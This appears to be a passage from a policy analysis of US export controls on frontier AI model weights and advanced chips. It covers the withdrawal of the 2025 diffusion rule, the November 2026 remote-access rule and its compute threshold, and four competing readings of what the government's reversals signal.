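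A licence can help prevent the theft of weights by setting conditions on how they are protected. The 2025 diffusion rule, for instance, required strict security at foreign sites that held controlled weights. Officials can also attach conditions about weights to hardware sales. When Commerce eased its policy on sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China in January 2026, it required some cloud companies to promise not to transfer weights trained on those chips, according to the National Law Review.

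The case for licensing is strongest if licences set security conditions for a lab's own servers in the United States, where most of the valuable copies are. A transfer licence can't set those conditions if the lab never exports its weights. A release licence could, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill doesn't set security standards for developers. The bill could even increase the risk of theft, because the Energy Department could demand a copy of the weights and would then have to guard it too.

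Distillation is a more serious problem for the licensing of weights, because someone can copy a model this way without its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer could easily produce as many exchanges as the average account did, about 670. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't check its records. But in April the White House's science and technology office also reported foreign campaigns to distil American models, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

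A licence for remote access could make such copying harder if providers had to verify their customers. But the account holders in Anthropic's complaint were already breaking the company's rules, and someone who lies to a company about their identity may also lie on a form that the company passes to BIS. Penalties for careless providers would still help somewhat, because a lab could no longer treat weak identity checks as a purely commercial decision.

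Distillation also has limits. The copier has to wait until the original is available and still needs chips for training, and its model may learn some abilities much better than others. The Center for Data Innovation warns that the copy may inherit the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Licensing weights may therefore preserve a lead over adversaries for a time, especially if chips are scarce too, but it does not fully keep capability from them, because they can still distil models and download open-weight ones.

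### Cost, delay and concentration

In an August 2026 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators warned that the administration's approach might lead customers who feared sudden interruptions to choose Chinese models. American developers would lose revenue, and the United States would lose its influence over how those customers use AI. But the senators blamed an unpredictable process and asked for a law with public rules. A licence system with clear criteria might reassure a customer such as a German hospital more than the present arrangement, under which a developer needs no licence until the government sends a letter requiring one.

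Even predictable licensing takes time. Government tests indicate that closed American models are roughly four to eight months ahead of open ones. If BIS took the full 90 days to decide on an application, the wait would use up between a third and three-quarters of that lead. The delay could harm a customer that wanted to use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers did. BIS could reduce the problem by approving a company's secure sites in advance and letting one licence cover later versions of a model, but officials would then examine less. A new version may have an ability that its predecessor lacked, and officials would learn of it only if the licence required the lab to report it.

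Licensing could also strengthen the largest companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, guards and evaluators over more customers and have the staff to negotiate with Washington. The usual remedy is to set a high threshold, because a company that can afford 10^26 training operations can probably afford an application. This protects small companies less under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold. A small company that adapted a very large open-weight model might have to join the programme or face fines of $1 million a day.

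Incumbents are also well placed to influence the drafting. Anthropic, which has both expertise and a commercial interest in the subject, has offered Congress a draft bill that would override some state laws. That interest doesn't make its proposals wrong. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Smaller developers would have more reason to trust a licensing law that stated the standard for refusing a licence, set a deadline for decisions and allowed appeals to a court. The two bills with published texts leave most of these provisions to officials or omit them.

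## The withdrawal of the 2025 rule and what the reversals signal

In January 2025 the Commerce Department already had a published rule for licensing weights, the diffusion rule, which did not depend on any of the bills described above. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the rule from the regulations in November 2026. Between those dates, it used a letter to restrict two Anthropic models more severely than the rule would have.

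### The announcement of May 2025

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind the rule, two days before most of the rule's duties were to begin and during President Trump's visit to the Middle East. According to ABC News, the department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*, adds a diplomatic reason, the tension with trading partners the rule had relegated to "second-tier" status.

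All three reasons could be extended to weights, though none was specific to them. A lab that wanted to store its weights abroad would have had to pay for guards and outside assessors, and a Polish company might well have resented the presumption that it could not hold an American model. But BIS had justified the weights control four months earlier by arguing that nobody can recall a copied file, and Commerce did not explain in May why that argument was wrong or no longer mattered.

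Companies and governments also complained mainly about the limits on chips. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD argued that these would push some countries towards Chinese AI technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on American AI. The European Commission welcomed the withdrawal, and its spokesman said EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits.

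Not all AI labs sided with the chipmakers. Anthropic, which buys chips but does not sell them, had publicly supported the rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to lower the number of chips that customers in some countries could buy without a licence.

The weights control probably drew less opposition because it would have affected few transactions. Hardly any developers had a model near the threshold, most transfers to companies from partner countries could go ahead under a licence exception, and labs that sell API access seldom want to transfer their weights.

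Commerce issued three guidance documents alongside the announcement, none of which restored a licence requirement for weights. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that BIS intended to treat any use of Huawei's Ascend chips as a violation of American controls, and to penalise companies that used AI chips to train or run Chinese models. BIS also promised a replacement rule.

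### Eighteen months without enforcement

The licence requirement for weights remained in the regulations, because a press release cannot repeal them. If an American lab had sent the weights of a model above the threshold to a customer's data centre in Brazil in the autumn of 2025, it would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. In practice the lab would have faced little risk, because Under Secretary Kessler had told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. But he or a successor could have withdrawn that instruction as easily as he gave it, so a company could rely on it more confidently for a transfer the following week than for a ten-year contract.

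According to Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the head of Congress's audit office, the Comptroller General, on 19 November 2025 to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them, but an agency that can suspend a regulation by announcement avoids that vote.

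The uncertainty probably mattered more for chips than for weights. Parts of the diffusion rule had repeated or reinforced older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied. Since November 2023, for example, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips went to a subsidiary in another country.

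NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the May 2025 announcement opened a way around this requirement, and that it is unclear how many chips left in the following year. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance to close the gap. It confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received.

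Commerce had meanwhile tried to write a replacement. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft that tied the licensing process to the size of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval. Buyers of larger clusters would have needed preliminary authorisation and had to accept inspections by American officials. An organisation wanting 200,000 or more chips in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

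In March, Commerce withdrew the draft, its first attempt at a new framework, from the government's regulatory tracking site without explanation. An American official told Reuters that it had never been more than an early draft. Commerce also said that month that it would not return to the diffusion rule.

### What the November 2026 rule removed

BIS released the replacement in mid-November and published it on 19 November 2026, when it took effect. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the summary says the diffusion rule "has never been enforced" and describes its removal as a formality that completes the announcement of May 2025. Three of the deleted provisions concerned weights:

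- ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry;
- section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad;
- licence exception AIA, which had allowed transfers to companies from partner countries.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also deleted two chip provisions, the exception for small quantities and the scheme for approved data-centre operators. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

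The withdrawal's effect on weights depends on where the developer trained the model. If weights count as technology or software, unpublished weights in the United States are now EAR99 items, and BIS can still require a licence for them by letter.

The change is larger for a French lab that trains a model in France on Nvidia chips. Now that BIS has deleted section 734.9(l), the lab can sell a copy to a bank in Morocco without US permission, and BIS would have trouble stopping the sale by letter unless it found another basis for jurisdiction. Of the powers over weights that BIS claimed in January 2025, jurisdiction over foreign-trained models like this one would be the hardest to recover without publishing a new rule.

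The deletion also restores a gap that the sponsors of the ENFORCE Act complained about in 2024. An EAR99 item generally needs no licence for a civilian buyer in China, so an American lab could sell its weights to a Chinese company that has no military ties and is not on a trade blacklist, unless BIS had first sent the lab a letter requiring a licence. No leading lab is known to want such a sale, and BIS might well act if it heard of one, but no published rule requires the lab to tell BIS beforehand.

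### What it added for chips

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had found they could rent them from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The licence requirement applies if either the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

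BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, it multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

- 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP for each chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

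The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which corresponds to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

A cluster of 750 chips is far too small to train a model the 2025 rule would have controlled. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 3 × 10^17 and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit makes more sense as a measure against other uses. BIS is concerned about running models as well as training them, and 750 chips can run a finished model for many users or distil a smaller one.

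WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the 2025 rule's allowance for small orders let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. But that allowance was for buyers outside the embargoed countries, while the new limit concerns computing power that reaches companies from those countries, and BIS has more reason to distrust them.

A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting its order between linked sites. If it rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore from an operator that runs the two as one system, BIS counts 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS will presume that its supplier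 knew of the forbidden use.

BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. The requirement doesn't apply to computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online store.

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", but it goes further in places. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS now interprets its 2023 rule as having always banned these rentals. Many companies thought it covered only the supply of chips, and some may now have to decide whether to report their past conduct as a violation.

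The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This nearly reverses the Brazilian customer's position. Under the diffusion rule, it could buy a limited number of chips without a licence but could not receive a frontier model's weights without one. It can now receive the weights without a licence, but its supplier needs one to send the advanced chips to run them.

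A Chinese company that wants to train a model on 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia faces a similar change. BIS can prevent the training by refusing the licence for the chips. If BIS grants it, the company needs no further licence under the control list to take the finished weights to Beijing. BIS could still forbid that transfer as a condition of the chip licence, much as Commerce did with some cloud companies in January 2026.

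### Did the state retreat from controlling weights?

There are at least four ways to read the sequence. Commerce's account comes closest to describing a retreat. Kessler said in May 2025 that the administration rejected its predecessor's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies" and would share American AI with trusted countries. On this view, officials decided that licensing weights would drive customers away from American companies and add little security, and the events of June 2026 were a brief emergency.

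If that is right, we would expect Commerce to have left models alone after May 2025, apart from rare and short interventions, and eventually to have deleted the weights entry. It did both. The June letter was in force for 18 of the 555 days between the announcement and the November rule, or about 3 percent. Commerce then deleted ECCN 4E091 only five months after a crisis in which officials had wanted to control a model quickly. If the crisis had convinced them that they needed a standing rule for weights, November would have been an easy time to revise the entry and start enforcing it.

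The strongest evidence that the administration had not given up its claim over models is that controls returned after 13 months. It required a licence for every foreign user of two models, which went well beyond the 2025 rule. Lutnick ended the requirement without conceding that he had lacked the power to impose it, and Kessler later told Congress that BIS still had tools to limit the spread of models. The government has retreated from a published rule for weights, but its officials still claim the power to restrict a particular model when they choose.

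### Did it change instruments?

Several lawyers who advise exporters see more continuity. Morrison Foerster describes a long-term trend since 2022 of expanding controls "in fits and starts", and the title of Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) presents the November rule as a sequel. Someone with this view would say that the government still wants to keep frontier AI from its adversaries and has found better tools than a worldwide licence for weights, because letters are faster, tests show what a model can do, and chips are harder to copy than files.

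One would then expect officials to replace each control they dropped with a new one aimed at the same danger. Much of the record fits. Commerce issued guidance on chips alongside the May 2025 announcement. In June 2026 the White House created a testing scheme, and ten days later Lutnick restricted two models by letter. The November rule both deleted the weights entry and imposed the data-centre control. It also lets BIS extend the new control to particular companies by letter, which adds the method Lutnick used in June to the rules for chips.

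But the new instruments do not cover everything the old one did. The November rule makes it harder for an adversary to train a model, but it does not require a lab to guard its weights at a foreign site, and it does not restrict a private sale of weights to a company in Brazil. A letter could stop such a sale only if officials learned of it in time.

The delays also make it hard to explain the reversals as a plan. For 13 months no new restriction on models replaced the one Commerce had stopped enforcing, and for about a year officials left companies unsure whether they could sell chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. A government deliberately replacing one instrument with another would probably have had the second ready.

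Disagreement inside the government may explain some of the reversals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, some of the reversals may show which officials were winning at the time. This possibility is an objection to all four readings, because each treats the state as a single actor with one aim.

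### Did it use controls to bargain?

A more suspicious account is that a general rule was of little use to officials who wanted to make deals, because they could demand nothing more from a company that met its conditions. After dropping the diffusion rule's fixed limits, the administration planned to negotiate access to chips country by country, according to Capacity, and within hours Nvidia and AMD announced large deals in Saudi Arabia. Licences for chips sent to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar they spent in their own countries.

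They would expect controls to apply to particular companies or countries, to loosen after a concession and to have few public terms. The Anthropic case matches all of this. Lutnick restricted one company, lifted the restriction after it changed its safeguards, and recorded a commitment on future releases that neither side has fully explained. OpenAI, which had comparable models, received no such letter. For chips, the February 2026 draft would have put the investment demand into a regulation for the largest buyers.

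The Emirates may be another example. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists a July 2026 easing of controls for the country. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. Such an arrangement rewards companies that have already reached agreements with Washington, though officials could also defend it as a sensible way to limit diversion.

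Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The timing of the Saudi deals proves little, because the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 and officials had to announce its withdrawal that week to spare companies from having to comply. Commerce also abandoned the draft with the investment demand, and the data-centre control in the November rule has a published limit that applies to every supplier.

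Bargaining explains the deletion of the weights entry least well. No company or government is known to have offered anything for it. Officials who wanted influence over AI labs might have done better to keep the entry, since they could have threatened any lab with enforcement. A defender of the bargaining account can reply that officials no longer needed the entry once they had seen how much a single letter achieved.

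Anthropic's concessions also differ in kind from the investments in the Gulf. They concerned safeguards, jailbreaks and access for government testers, all related to the danger officials had cited. Regulators often lift a restriction when a company fixes the problem behind it. Showing that the June order was a bargaining tool in the stronger sense would require evidence that officials demanded something unrelated, such as concessions in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

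### Did it gain a veto without a capability?

The fourth account is that the government depends on AI companies. Officials have learned that they can make a company withdraw a frontier model within hours, but they cannot build a comparable model or run the one they have stopped. They also rely on companies to find and repair the model's faults. People who hold this view think the government has gained power over companies' customers but little over the technology.

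This fits the June order closely. Amazon's researchers found the weakness, and Anthropic's engineers built the classifier that allowed the model to return. Agencies kept using Anthropic's models under the company's control while their government restricted two of them. Officials did not get a copy of the weights under any public document from the affair. The November rule is similar because BIS can block chip shipments to a foreign data centre but gains no computing power of its own by doing so.

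"Veto" overstates the government's power, which does not cover a release to Americans and may not cover API access. On paper, its power over transfers of weights was broader in January 2025 than it is now, so it has gained power only in what officials have shown they can do in practice.

Second, most regulators can forbid products that they could not make. An aviation authority can ground an airliner without owning an aircraft factory, and few people conclude from this that airlines are more powerful than the state. The comparison is imperfect because intelligence agencies and the armed forces want to use frontier models themselves, including to find weaknesses in government systems. Forbidding a model they need may harm them as well as the developer.

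The government also has some technical ability of its own. The National Security Agency checked Amazon's findings in June, and government evaluators test unreleased models. They can judge a model that they could not have built, which makes officials less dependent on developers' assurances.

### Facts that fit more than one account

The removal of the June controls after 18 days is the most ambiguous event because it fits all four accounts. The shortness of the restriction could indicate a retreat, and Anthropic's commitments could indicate bargaining. Voluntary testing replaced the letter as the means of supervision, which fits a change of instruments. Officials also had to wait for Anthropic to repair its product, which is consistent with the fourth account.

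Commerce's deletion of ECCN 4E091 could mean that the government has lost interest in controlling model weights, or that it prefers to control models through letters and chip controls. Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools at BIS's disposal rules out a complete retreat, but it doesn't show whether he expects to use those tools or hopes to negotiate without having to use them.

On the record to date, a change of instruments best describes where policy has ended up, but it is less convincing as an account of what anyone intended in May 2025. Bargaining explains the end of the June restriction better than its beginning, since officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and had specific evidence of a weakness. The fourth account is compatible with the other three, because a government may be unable to build or run a frontier model whether it retreats, changes its instruments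 or makes deals.

### Signs that would separate them

Some future events would be easier to interpret than those of 2025 and 2026.

| Event | Would support | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| BIS creates a new control-list entry for weights | A change of instruments, this time back towards published rules | A retreat |
| Officials let a lab export a model's weights after their own testers have warned about it | A retreat | A change of instruments |
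| BIS sends a letter to one developer after an unrelated dispute, and none to rivals with similar models | Bargaining | A change of instruments |
| BIS sends the same letter to every developer with a comparable model | A change of instruments | Bargaining and a retreat |
| Congress passes a licensing law with public criteria, deadlines and appeals | A change of instruments | A retreat; bargaining too, if officials follow the criteria |
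| Testing becomes compulsory, with a power to refuse release | A change of instruments; a wider veto | A retreat |
| The government holds a model's weights and can run them for its own purposes | A capability as well as a veto | A veto without a capability |

A licensing law would reveal more about the administration if the administration had asked for it than if Congress had passed it over the president's objection. Compulsory testing would give officials information, but unless they could also refuse a release, developers would not need the state's permission.

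Government custody of weights needs the most care to interpret. A copy that evaluators delete after a two-week test in a classified laboratory would not give the government a lasting capability. The armed forces would still depend on the developer if they ran a model under a contract that the developer could end, and only its engineers could update the model. The clearest case of custody would be a copy that agencies may keep, modify and use without the developer's help, but no such arrangement is publicly known.

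Outsiders could also check whether officials had asked for concessions unrelated to safety if the White House published its existing testing framework, or if Commerce and Anthropic released the "protocols" mentioned in Lutnick's letter of 26 June.

BIS can soon change course on chips, because the November rule is an interim final rule, which BIS put into effect before asking for comments. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. If BIS later raises the limit of 12 million units for everyone, it will have relaxed a general rule. If it keeps the limit but grants licences mainly to data centres whose owners or governments have promised investment in the United States, there will be stronger evidence that it is using the controls to bargain.
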